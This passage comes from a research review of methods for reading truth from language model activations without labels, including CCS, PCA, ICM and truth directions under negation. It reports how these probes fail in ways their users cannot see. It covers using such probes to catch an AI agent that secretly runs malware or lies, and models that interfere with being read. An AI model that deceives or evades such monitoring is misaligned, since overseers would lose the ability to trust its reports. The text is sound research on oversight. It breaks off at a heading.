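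*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) uses a toy model to show how combinations of inputs can become readable as a by-product. Newgas trained a network with 1,000 neurons to compute, for each of the 4,950 pairs among 100 inputs, whether both inputs were active. Every neuron contributed to every answer, and a different weighted sum of the same neurons can give any other function of two inputs, including XOR. In Newgas's simplified version of the circuit, reading whether both inputs are active takes weights of 4. The same arithmetic gives weights of up to 13 for XOR, and larger weights amplify noise. A probe with a penalty on large weights will therefore tend to find a plain feature rather than an XOR when both fit the data.

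Real activations show a similar ordering. In the LLaMA-2 experiment, "not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third principal components, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. This ordering partly protects ordinary labelled probes from irrelevant combinations, but contrast pairs remove that protection. Subtracting the means removes the label on its own, and taking the difference within each pair removes the word on its own, so combinations are the only distractions left that a probe could find instead of truth.

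### Alice's stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues concede that real data would hardly contain a stray "Banana", so their second experiment plants a more natural distraction, a character's opinion. The prompt describes Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone agrees with and copies. The review is followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The text ends with a request for an opinion and the words "I think it is", followed by the label.

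On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and failed to predict the review's sentiment. The CCS runs no longer split into two groups. Results were similar at every layer tested. One mention of Alice's view was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but not in T5-FLAN-XXL. For that model, Farquhar and colleagues repeated the opinion five times, with additions such as "She says it's clearly positive", and even then the CCS results varied between seeds. They suspect that training the model to follow instructions made it more robust.

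The result shows that the probes followed the planted sentence, but not that they detected an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only register whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurs in both the planted sentence and the label. Such repetition is also a product of the label and something earlier in the text. A version in which Alice "loved" or "hated" the film would help distinguish the two explanations, because the label would never repeat her words.

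The prompt also makes the right answer ambiguous. If everyone copies Alice, "I think it is positive" is true whenever Alice said "positive", regardless of the review's sentiment. A probe for the truth of that final sentence would also follow Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues score such a probe as wrong because they want it to detect the review's sentiment.

### Alice's habit with companies

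In the third experiment, the prompt gives three worked examples in which Alice names the topic of a short text. It then gives a fourth text with two possible topics, without stating Alice's opinion of it. In the ordinary version, all her answers in the examples are correct. In the modified version, she answers correctly for an album but wrongly for two companies, and the prompt explains that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company". The contrast pair completes the fourth example with Alice saying "Choice 1" in one half and "Choice 2" in the other.

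Half of the test texts concern companies, and the rest come from thirteen other categories. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other categories to decide which side of the probe to call "true". A probe that follows Alice's opinion would therefore score well on those categories and close to 0% on companies. Choosing the side again for companies would have hidden this reversal.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer for companies while remaining accurate on the other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate on companies. The activations still visibly grouped by company and non-company, which Farquhar and colleagues take as a sign that these two methods could also have failed. The accuracy figures do not support that conclusion for the prompts they tested.

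| Planted feature | Chinchilla-70B | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word after a film review | PCA and k-means find the word; CCS splits between seeds | Similar, with lower accuracy | More resistant; some CCS runs find the word |
| Alice's stated opinion of the review | All three methods find it after one mention | Mostly the same | Takes about five mentions; CCS varies by seed |
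| Alice's habit with companies | Nearly half of CCS runs follow Alice; PCA and k-means mostly do not | CCS mostly detects whether the text is about a company, with either prompt | Accurate with either prompt |

Alice had said nothing about the final text here, so word repetition cannot explain the CCS runs that followed Alice's opinion. The right answer is still ambiguous, because for a text about a company, the wrong choice is the correct prediction of what Alice says.

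Laurito and colleagues repeated this experiment on three smaller models, including Mistral-7B, and could not reproduce the effect. Most CCS probes on Mistral were accurate on companies, and none tracked Alice's opinion. PCA scored 100% on companies even with the biased prompt. But Mistral's own answers did track her opinion, and their accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B's answers fell from 97% to 17%.

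This failed replication is good evidence in favour of unsupervised probing, because in Mistral the top principal component recovered the correct topic on data where most of the model's answers were wrong. The misleading prefix that Burns and colleagues used lowered the accuracy of models' answers much less than this biased prompt did. The biased prompt also reduced Mistral's accuracy on the other topics from 98% to 62%, so it made the model worse at the task as well as making it imitate Alice.

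Laurito and colleagues think the results most likely differ because of model size. Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral and may represent Alice's habit more distinctly. The comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in their training and the two teams took activations from different depths (layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla, and three-quarters of the way through Mistral).

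### Three ways to ask the same question

The last of the four prompt experiments compares three wordings that a researcher might reasonably choose for TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, without planting a rival feature. The default prompt presents a question and a proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is true or false. The "literal" version first gives instructions to read each question literally, research it carefully and avoid common myths. The "professor" version presents the same instructions as addressed to a Professor Smith, whose responses follow.

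On Chinchilla, the default prompt produced less accurate classifiers than either alternative, especially with PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic in T5-FLAN-XXL, and accuracy on T5-11B mostly stayed at chance. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method which detects what the model knows should not depend on the choice of prompt. Without labels, a researcher would have no principled way to decide which prompt to trust.

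A defender of CCS could reply that the instructions matter. Burns and colleagues had said that the method works only if the model evaluates the text while processing it, and asking the model to be careful might make it do so. Laurito and colleagues ran a version of the experiment that bears on this. They found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and their results on it varied too much to interpret, so they switched to CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims that includes common misconceptions. The figures are for Mistral-7B.

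| Method | Default (%) | Literal (%) | Professor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| PCA | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |

The labelled probe did equally well with every wording, so the correct answers were no harder to read with the default prompt. The instructions didn't improve the model's own answers either, which were 72%, 71% and 65% accurate. The instructions seem to have made the difference between true and false more prominent without making it easier to read. Laurito and colleagues suggest instead that the nature of the knowledge itself changes when the model simulates a careful expert. The labelled probe's constant score doesn't rule that out, because the probe was fitted separately for each wording.

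### Whether the candidates are few enough to check

Burns hoped to deal with rival features by finding all of them and then identifying the model's own view among perhaps three candidates. Farquhar and colleagues doubt both steps. They argue that a model predicting internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures, believers in various superstitions and famous people hold to be true. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so having limited dimensions need not keep the number of candidates small.

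Even a short list could be hard to check, because the opinions competing with the model's own may not be human. Burns's test relied on questions too hard for any person, on which human opinion should be undecided. Farquhar and colleagues reply that an advanced system may also simulate other advanced systems. It might represent an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong only about the point in question, because it is useful to reason about what would follow from being wrong. That agent would also have confident answers to questions too hard for people. Farquhar and colleagues also expect some features to appear only with particular prompts, so the list might not include the model's own view.

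These arguments are about what models probably represent, and Farquhar and colleagues say they lack solid empirical evidence against the short list. To look for some, they built a dataset of propositions that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and tried to show that CCS would find the beliefs of people with that stance. They got inconsistent predictors with low accuracy. Possible reasons included a mistaken hypothesis, a model too weak to notice the pattern, and an error in the code. Most of them still thought their hypothesis was 90–95% likely to be correct, though one put it at 75%, and they were less confident than before the experiment.

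The XOR results make the problem worse. Speakers' opinions are a limited and recognizable class of rivals, but if a model also encodes how the label combines with arbitrary properties of the question, every property it encodes could add a candidate. Ten basic features have 1,023 possible XORs if combinations of any number of them count. This is an upper limit rather than an estimate, because combinations of many features may be too weak to detect or may not be encoded at all.

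On any one dataset, few candidates may be strong enough to matter. Schouten and Bloem found one large eigenvalue on Amazon reviews and two on COPA, which fits Burns's view that the list of candidates is short. But the list evidently changes with the data and the prompt, and the method doesn't ensure that the model's own view is always on it. The central disagreement is about whether it is. Farquhar and colleagues see no evidence that CCS has ever recovered the model's own knowledge, rather than the view of some simulated speaker who agrees with the human labels on the data used.

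They find it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge. A demonstration of that difference would change their minds, as would an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the recovered features, or a loss whose logic singles that knowledge out. A comment under their post questions whether a model trained only to predict human text has any knowledge of its own to find. On that view, the model contains only simulated humans, and the closest thing to its own knowledge is an average of human opinion before the model adjusts it to the speaker. If that is right, there is no correct choice of "real" candidate for models such as Chinchilla, though there might be for models that further training has given a stable character.

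### Removing the distraction before the search

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove planted features while keeping truth. Their method, cluster normalization, averages the two activations in each contrast pair and groups pairs with similar averages. It then subtracts the averages for the first and second labels within each group instead of over the whole dataset, and rescales each group. They then train the probe on the result.

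Averaging the two texts in a pair cancels features that take opposite values in them, such as the label and whether the text is correct, and keeps features they share, such as "Banana". If the grouping works, every pair in one group ends in "Banana". Within that group, label × word is 1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one, so subtracting each label's average sets it to zero. Subtracting these averages doesn't remove correctness, because which text in the pair is correct still varies from review to review.

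The table gives mean accuracy at predicting review sentiment from Mistral-7B's activations. Laurito and colleagues subtracted averages over the whole test set rather than within each group, because they wanted probes that work on new data.

| Method | Random words (%) | Alice's stated opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe | 94 | 85 |
| PCA | 51 | 68 |
| PCA with cluster normalization | 81 | 69 |
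| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 77 | 77 |

The method recovered much of the accuracy lost to random words. When the distraction was Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but hardly affected PCA. It usually helped in five other models too, though Phi-2 did worse with it in the opinion experiment. Without the method, the opinion was also less distracting in Mistral than in Chinchilla. Most ordinary CCS probes on Mistral scored near chance on the reviews, but only a few had learned Alice's opinion.

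The method assumes that the average of a pair carries no information about the correct answer. Laurito and colleagues say this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. It could easily fail, because both members of a pair share the review's sentiment. If the grouping separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, "positive" would be correct for every pair in the favourable group. Subtracting each group's average would then remove the information about truth, just as it removes the information about "Banana". The scores of 77% and 81% suggest that this did not happen on a large scale, but a researcher without labels could not detect it directly.

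Cluster normalization also can't help when the dataset doesn't form separate groups. It barely changed the results for the three prompt wordings, because every question in a run had the same instructions. Laurito and colleagues state that the method does not distinguish a model's knowledge from simulated knowledge.

### Adding more properties of truth

EleutherAI took the opposite approach and added requirements for the direction itself. Its method, VINC-S, starts from the two properties that PCA on contrast differences favours, confidence and consistency, and lets a researcher weight them separately. It adds paraphrase invariance and, optionally, supervision, which favours a gap between the averages of labelled true and false examples. As in Schouten and Bloem's method, the best direction is an eigenvector, so different random seeds cannot produce different directions as they can with CCS.

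Testing whether a feature stays the same across paraphrases of a question cannot rule out that it tracks a speaker's opinion. The test would count against a feature that tracks the random word "Banana" if paraphrases of the same question ended in different random words, but not if they all ended in the same one.

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on twelve tasks, using models trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. It trained the probes on easier questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's. Averaged over all layers, VINC-S reached an AUROC of 0.648 with its best settings. The difference between the averages of labelled true and false examples scored 0.630, and PCA on contrast differences scored 0.611. EleutherAI chose the best settings by their results on this benchmark, which inflates VINC-S's lead.

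The confidence part turned out to be important, although EleutherAI had expected it to be useless because it has no basis in logic. The consistency part lowered the scores over all layers, and paraphrase invariance helped slightly if at all. EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. The test may have put every method that uses contrast pairs at a disadvantage, because the probes learned from activations at the answer token, which the models' special training had not covered.

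## Realistic rivals to truth: agreement, politics and toxicity

The failures that Farquhar and colleagues produced with planted words and opinions could be artefacts of odd prompts. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether unsupervised methods also fail on data closer to real uses, in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and the longer *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared easier datasets with ones where a property is more salient than truth, where true and false examples are not equally common, or where some questions have no factual answer. No method they tried handled any of these difficulties reliably.

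They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. The models had to judge each claim immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

| Method | How it scores a claim | Labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Compares the model's probabilities for the two answers, such as "True" and "False" | None |
| Random few-shot prompting | Does the same after worked examples with random labels | None |
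| Bootstrapped prompting | Does the same after examples that the model labelled itself over several rounds | None |
| CCS and PCA | Fit a probe to contrast pairs | None |
| Random probe | Uses an untrained direction, as a measure of salience | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Fits a probe to number comparisons such as "72 is larger than 61" | Easy task only |
| CCS plus easy labels | Minimizes the CCS loss and the error on the easy task together | Easy task only |
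| Ensembles | Add up the scores of 128 or 256 random probes or principal components | None, or easy task only |

Probes and prompts with correct labels for the task itself served as ceilings. The unsupervised probes also got some help from labels, because the researchers took activations from the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths problems and gave each probe whichever sign had the higher AUROC.

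### What the methods found instead of the answer

The maths test uses GSM8K. Each prompt contains a problem, two solutions, one of them correct, and a question about whether the first is more correct than the second. One version includes a statement that a professor gave the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. In the other versions, one randomly chosen solution has extra punctuation or is written in the past or future tense.

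The other two datasets needed no planted feature. LIAR contains political claims from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, with labels for properties such as toxicity and sexual explicitness.

| Data | What the prompt asks | Rival property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | Which is more correct? | A professor's answer | Most methods lose over 10 points of accuracy |
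| Maths solutions | Which is more correct? | Extra punctuation | Most stay within 5 points |
| Maths solutions | Which is more correct? | Changed tense | Most stay within 2 points |
| Political claims | Is it factually correct? | Left or right leaning | All except the PCA ensembles follow leaning more than correctness |
| News comments | Is it sexually explicit? | Toxicity | All except bootstrapped prompting follow toxicity about as much as explicitness, or more |

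Canavan and colleagues think the losses on maths differ because the professor's answer is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. This is still a hypothesis, because they also use the size of the loss as their evidence for salience. An independent measure would be how well random directions separate the solutions by each planted feature.

The professor's effect has another possible explanation. In ordinary text, a professor's answer is good evidence of which solution is right, and nothing in the model's input indicates that this professor answers at random. A probe that perfectly read the model's estimate of correctness would therefore also favour the professor's answer. Punctuation and tense carry no such evidence, so the results on maths fit both explanations.

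The political claims are a more serious problem for unsupervised methods. The question in the prompt is explicitly about factual correctness, with no distraction added, yet the methods still mostly recover which side a claim comes from. The easy-to-hard probe did too, although it was trained on truth labels. The model may rate claims from one side as more plausible, in which case the probes could be detecting its estimate of correctness. An 8-billion-parameter model may also lack the knowledge to judge many of these claims, which would leave little difference between true and false ones for a probe to find. Under any of these explanations, a researcher who called the two groups "true" and "false" would be wrong about what separates them.

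The problem also occurs outside politics, in the news comments. The truth of "This comment is sexually explicit" depends only on whether the comment is explicit, but most methods sorted the comments at least as much by toxicity. Naming a property in the prompt therefore doesn't ensure that a method finds it.

### When nearly all the examples are true

People would like to use these methods to find rare events, such as an AI system breaking a rule, but almost all the available examples would then be harmless. This should be a problem for CCS and PCA because they subtract the average activation for each answer.

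Suppose being true adds 1 to a text's score along some direction, being false subtracts 1, and a share q of the claims are correct. Among texts that end in "True", this contribution averages q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. Subtracting the average leaves 2 − 2q for the correct claims and −2q for the incorrect ones, and the variance is 4q(1 − q).

| Share of correct claims | Score of a correct claim | Score of an incorrect claim | Variance due to truth |
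|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 | none in the data | 0 |

When 99% of the claims are correct, the gap between correct and incorrect claims is still 2, so truth is as separable as before. But it accounts for only a twenty-fifth as much variance, so a method that looks for salient features is much more likely to find something else. At 100%, truth no longer varies. The same calculation applies when nearly all the claims are false.

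This prediction held only partly for maths solutions. CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct than when half were. When every training solution was wrong, they did at least as well as on balanced data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* calls this surprising and offers no explanation.

The model may represent some wrong solutions as more wrong than others. If a blatant mistake scores −2 and a subtle one −0.5, subtracting the average leaves that difference intact. A probe could then learn a direction from "obviously wrong" to "nearly right", with correct solutions further along it. Correct solutions may vary less in this way, which would explain why the probe learns less from them. If this is what happened, the direction may encode how plausible a solution looks, and a solution with a well-hidden error can look plausible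 but still be wrong.

The success is also limited because AUROC measures only the ranking, and the researchers used labels to decide which end of it was "true". The scores average zero on the training data, so a threshold of zero would classify some of the wrong training solutions as correct, typically about half.

Results were worse on a more realistic task, detecting malicious computer commands. Each example is a sequence of ten commands from an AI agent that is either doing its assigned job or secretly downloading and running a dummy malware file. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. That probe, which never sees the training sequences, scored 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one, below the 0.75 that CCS could reach on balanced data.

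Unsupervised methods did poorly even on the balanced version, which Canavan and colleagues attribute to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences have similar lengths, so a probe that picks up on length will not separate them well. A weaker model also wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. Some of the success on this task may therefore come from recognizing which model wrote the commands rather than from detecting malice.

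### Confident answers to questions without facts

Some questions have no factual answer, and others are too hard for the model. A good method should give both kinds intermediate scores. To test this, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political statements about what ought to be done, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. They compared the spread of scores in the two halves of the data:

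relative confidence = ½V(maths) / [½V(maths) + ½V(politics) + ¼(difference between the averages)²]

V is the variance of the scores. Suppose every maths score is 1 or −1. The measure then behaves as follows with invented scores for the political statements.

| Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.2 and −0.2 | 96% |
| 1 and −1 | 50% |
| All 4 | 11% |

All the unsupervised methods and all the easy-to-hard methods stayed below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on maths. If the political and maths halves have the same average score, a value below 60% means the political scores spread at least 82% as widely as the maths scores.

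A low value can also mean that a method has separated the two halves from each other, as in the last row. CCS did this, in effect learning to tell maths from politics. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the maths solutions well but ended up classifying every liberal answer as correct. Only this second failure is overconfidence about politics. CCS's failure is due in large part to the artificial mixture, as the researchers acknowledge.

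If a method cleanly splits political statements with no factual answer into "true" and "false", that is evidence against the claim that it has found truth. Factual truth can't separate such statements, so the method must be responding to something else. It may respond to the same thing on factual claims, and this could go unnoticed if the results mostly match the correct answers. For example, a method that tracks what a typical liberal speaker would agree with will look accurate on any topic where such a speaker is usually right.

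This evidence isn't conclusive. Some philosophers hold that statements about what ought to be done can be true, and a model might treat the liberal ones as true in the same way it does correct arithmetic. A rule could also follow truth in maths and endorsement in politics. Some methods are bound to produce a confident split whatever the question, because the CCS loss penalizes a probe for outputs near 0.5. A fairer test fits the probe to facts alone and then applies it to political statements. The easy-to-hard probe, trained only on number comparisons, comes close to this, and it also stayed below 60%.

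### Searching for labels instead of a direction

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method behind *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, doesn't use activations. It searches for a set of true/false labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. The score of a set of labels is

score = α × (sum of log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

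where α sets the balance between the two parts. The model supplies the probabilities by reading the other labelled examples in its prompt. A contradiction is, for example, two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "True". Without this penalty, the search sometimes gives every example the same label, which is perfectly predictable and useless.

The search starts from about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, though less often as the search goes on. The resulting labels serve as worked examples in a prompt or as training data.

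On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, models fine-tuned on these labels scored within about a point of models fine-tuned on the correct ones. The labels also worked better than equally accurate labels made by randomly corrupting the correct ones, so their errors follow a pattern that the model can learn.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* presents mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues' objection that many features besides truth are logically consistent. But mutual predictability can be high for any concept that the model can recognize from examples. Suppose that, on six political claims, the model could predict each label with probability 0.95 if the labels followed party, and 0.7 if they followed the facts. The sums of log probabilities would be −0.31 and −2.14, so the party labels would score higher under ICM. The contradiction penalty wouldn't help if neither party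 contradicted itself.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ran ICM on survey questions to find the opinions of particular groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Using the inferred labels as examples, Llama 3.1 70B predicted a group's most common answer to new US survey questions 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% using the group's real answers. Equally accurate but less coherent labels did about eight points worse. Labels that fit together can therefore express a viewpoint as well as they express truth. But the prompt named the viewpoint, so the study shows that ICM can be steered towards opinions, not that it produces them when the prompt asks for facts.

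Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, defend coherence against the charge that it would settle on any consistent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They define coherence as the joint probability of a whole set of answers according to the model. In one of their examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, while everyone else chooses independently among other sauces. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, even though other sauces are more popular for each food. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model has absorbed so many facts that most false belief systems will be less coherent than the truth. They leave open whether this is enough to single out one best set of answers.

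Their most direct evidence comes from a very small model judging maths solutions by GPT-5, some of them deliberately deceptive. The judge gave the deceptive solutions higher probability than the honest ones when it considered each solution alone. But the deceptive solutions were worse at predicting one another, so they could be detected by their lower coherence. This supports the defence in the case of errors made up on request. The support is weaker in the case of popular ideologies and misconceptions, because many people have written about them consistently and the model has therefore also learned to predict them.

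Later work also casts doubt on how much mutual predictability contributes. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* describes a probe built on the same idea, which did about as well as CCS. Both, in effect, look for a direction with a wide gap between two groups. In the same paper, examples with random labels came within a point of correctly labelled ones on Alpaca, a set of paired responses to instructions. On GSM8K, random labels reached about 61% and correct ones about 68%, and two rounds of bootstrapping closed much of that difference.

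They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA data. The contradiction rule there forces answers to share a label whenever their real labels match. If several different cities must all be "the biggest" or all not be, the model can work out that none of them is right. This leak may explain some of ICM's 91% accuracy on that dataset, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because accuracy fell only moderately when the original researchers removed the rule.

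Nobody has reported running ICM on the political claims or the news comments. Canavan and colleagues instead used bootstrapped prompting, a related method that takes less compute and has similar accuracy. It was the only method that resisted toxicity on the news comments, but its labels followed political leaning on LIAR, and it labelled every liberal answer in the mixed data as true. Until someone tests ICM on these data, there is little reason to expect it to do better. ICM can also miss a preference that is not salient in what the model knows. For example, it did no better than guessing when the "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun.

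### How far ensembles and easy labels helped

Even if the most salient feature is the wrong one, truth may be among the next few. Ensembles combine many probes in an attempt to capture it. One version adds probes one at a time and reverses the sign of any probe that disagrees with the running total on more than half the examples. This aligns the probes' signs, but if most of the probes respond to political leaning, the total will too.

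The other version gives more weight to probes that do well on the labelled number comparisons. The weights are proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance, but it would still get only 30% of the total weight if there were 127 other probes at chance. Probes with widely spread scores also count for more, which again favours salient features. Rescaling every probe to the same spread should have fixed this, but it lowered accuracy on the maths problems with the professor.

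Ensembles of principal components avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity on the news comments. Adding easy labels to the CCS loss helped only in some cases. It helped most clearly on malicious commands, where the score was 0.87, but that result depended on using the larger model. Cluster normalization, tested only on the professor's answers, made no appreciable difference.

These experiments cover prompts and linear probes on one family of models. They don't test methods that fine-tune the model, consistency requirements more complex than those of CCS, or models that deliberately interfere with attempts to read them. A researcher could also use a rough classifier to rebalance a lopsided training set before fitting a probe, though the classifier might itself track a salient but irrelevant feature.

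### Why nobody would notice

In each of these tests, the researchers could see the failure because they had labels. Without labels, a probe that follows political leaning looks just like one that follows truth. Its loss is low on new pairs, its scores are confident, and other methods agree with it because they have found the same salient feature. A good score on GSM8K beforehand would not have revealed the problem.

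An unsupervised method can work for a while and then fail without its user noticing. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports an attempt to reproduce ICM on Alpaca in which the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished. Someone with correct labels could have stopped the search at the peak, but ICM is meant for people who don't have them.

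Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on labelled data that contain the difficulties expected in real use. People can't label lawbreaking that is too subtle for them to notice, so a system that looks for it can only be tested on stand-in data. In a discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who supervised some of the follow-up work said he cares most about the case where a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

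## Negation, layers and task types: truth directions that hold only on their own data

Political claims and news comments vary in many ways, so an unlabelled search can easily find the wrong property in them. Short factual statements written from a template vary in little besides truth, and their activations form much clearer true and false clusters. But a direction that separates these statements perfectly can fail or reverse when a researcher adds the word "not", reads a different layer, or switches from statements about locations to statements about counts.

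### How a template produces two clusters

Marks and Tegmark wrote most of their datasets from fixed templates. For "The city of [city] is in [country]", they used only cities with more than 500,000 people, and left out city-states and names that two cities share. Each city appears once with its own country and once with a wrong one. They drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements. Otherwise, a country with many large cities, such as China, would have appeared mostly in true statements, and the word "China" alone would have helped predict the label.

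The number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", use only numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine. Marks and Tegmark chose this range for the sake of the plots. The model they examined spaces numbers unevenly, with one and ten much further apart than fifty and sixty, so when small numbers were included, the top principal components mostly showed how large the numbers were rather than which statements were true.

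In LLaMA-2-13B, the top principal component of the city statements also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including varied facts that other researchers had collected, so the clusters are not purely a product of the template. This counts against a feature specific to cities, but the component could still reflect a feature that goes along with truth in all statements without negation, because almost none of the statements contained "not".

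### Probes that reverse on "not"

The first clear failure came from probes trained with labels. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false on topics such as animals, companies and inventions, and found that they also worked on topics left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this on a 60-layer, 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true.

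| Test statements | Layer 52 (%) | Layer 56 (%) | Layer 60 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, after extra training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, after extra training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

The probes tested on negated facts were also trained on the same facts without "not" and on 550 labelled negations about companies. For the test on negated company statements, the two topics were swapped. Even with this extra training, accuracy stayed between 53% and 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that matches truth in the training data but not in slightly more general contexts.

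A probe that was 82% accurate on facts would be 18% accurate on their negations if it reversed completely. The actual figures of 37% to 41% suggest a partial reversal, which a mixture of two features can produce. Suppose that each activation has two coordinates, one for how closely the city and country are associated and one for truth, and that these properties shift the activation with strengths a and g respectively.

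| Statement | Truth value | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (a, g) |
| Paris is in Peru | false | (−a, −g) |
| Paris is not in Peru | true | (−a, g) |
| Paris is not in France | false | (a, −g) |

A labelled probe trained only on the first two statements cannot separate the two coordinates. The direction from the average false activation to the average true one is (a, g), which mixes both. Along this direction, "Paris is in France" scores a² + g², but "Paris is not in Peru", which is equally true, scores g² − a², whose sign depends on which property is stronger.

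| a, g | Score of true statement without "not" | Score of true statement with "not" | AUROC on negated statements | Cosine between the two axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 10 | −8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 2, 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.8 |

The last column compares the axis that separates plain statements, (a, g), with the one that separates negated statements, (−a, g). The two axes point in nearly opposite directions when association dominates, perpendicular directions when the two properties are equally strong, and nearly the same direction when truth dominates. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the axes for city statements and their negations were opposite at layer 6, roughly perpendicular at layer 11 and aligned at layer 15.

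They saw a similar change with model size. True and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model and in the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller model would show opposite directions if it mainly encoded whether the first number is larger.

Like association, the probability that the model assigns to a text would produce the reversal. This probability correlates with truth at 0.85 for city statements and at −0.63 for their negations, because "France" is the most probable country even after "The city of Paris is not in". The reversal under negation therefore shows that there is a confound, but not which one.

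### A second dimension for polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to explain the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann had found. They describe a two-dimensional subspace in which true and false statements separate whether or not they contain "not". One of its directions, the vertical axis in the example above, is a general truth direction. The other, the horizontal axis, is sensitive to polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated. True statements score high on it if they are affirmative and low if they are negated. They found this structure in four models from the LLaMA and Gemma families.

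Training on both kinds of statement recovers the general direction. Across all four statements in the example, the true ones average (0, g) and the false ones (0, −g), so association cancels out. Bürger and colleagues built a classifier on this idea, trained it on simple labelled statements and tested it on lies that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct told in 52 more realistic scenarios. *Truth is Universal* reports an accuracy of 95% for the classifier, 79% (±8 points) for logistic regression and 73% (±12 points) for CCS.

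A reader asked whether the general direction is a single feature or a combination of narrower ones that would diverge on, say, French text. Bürger replied that the researchers could not rule this out, since nobody can test every change of data. The direction did generalize to new topics, new types of statement and different closing punctuation. Including negation in the training data removes only the confounds that reverse with "not".

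### Layers that had not yet separated truth from association

Poulis and colleagues measured the two directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. If these shares are taken as a² and g² in the example, the cosine between the two axes is about −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12.

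This explains why their probes reversed on negated city statements in layers 4 to 10 but not later. The early probes had learned a confound, but they also used activations from layers where truth, as distinct from association, was only weakly present. Their failure is therefore not evidence against a truth representation in later layers. Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition in the model's processing rather than a permanent property of its truth directions.

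Levinstein and Herrmann's result needs another explanation, because they probed layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model. Truth may no longer be prominent so close to the output, where activations mainly serve to predict the next token. Their statements were also less uniform than the city templates, and their probe was a four-layer neural network, which has more ways to fit accidental features than a linear probe. Marks and Tegmark used linear probes, middle layers and curated statements, and found that training on city statements with and without "not" did improve accuracy on negated translations. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters.

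### From recalling a fact to counting

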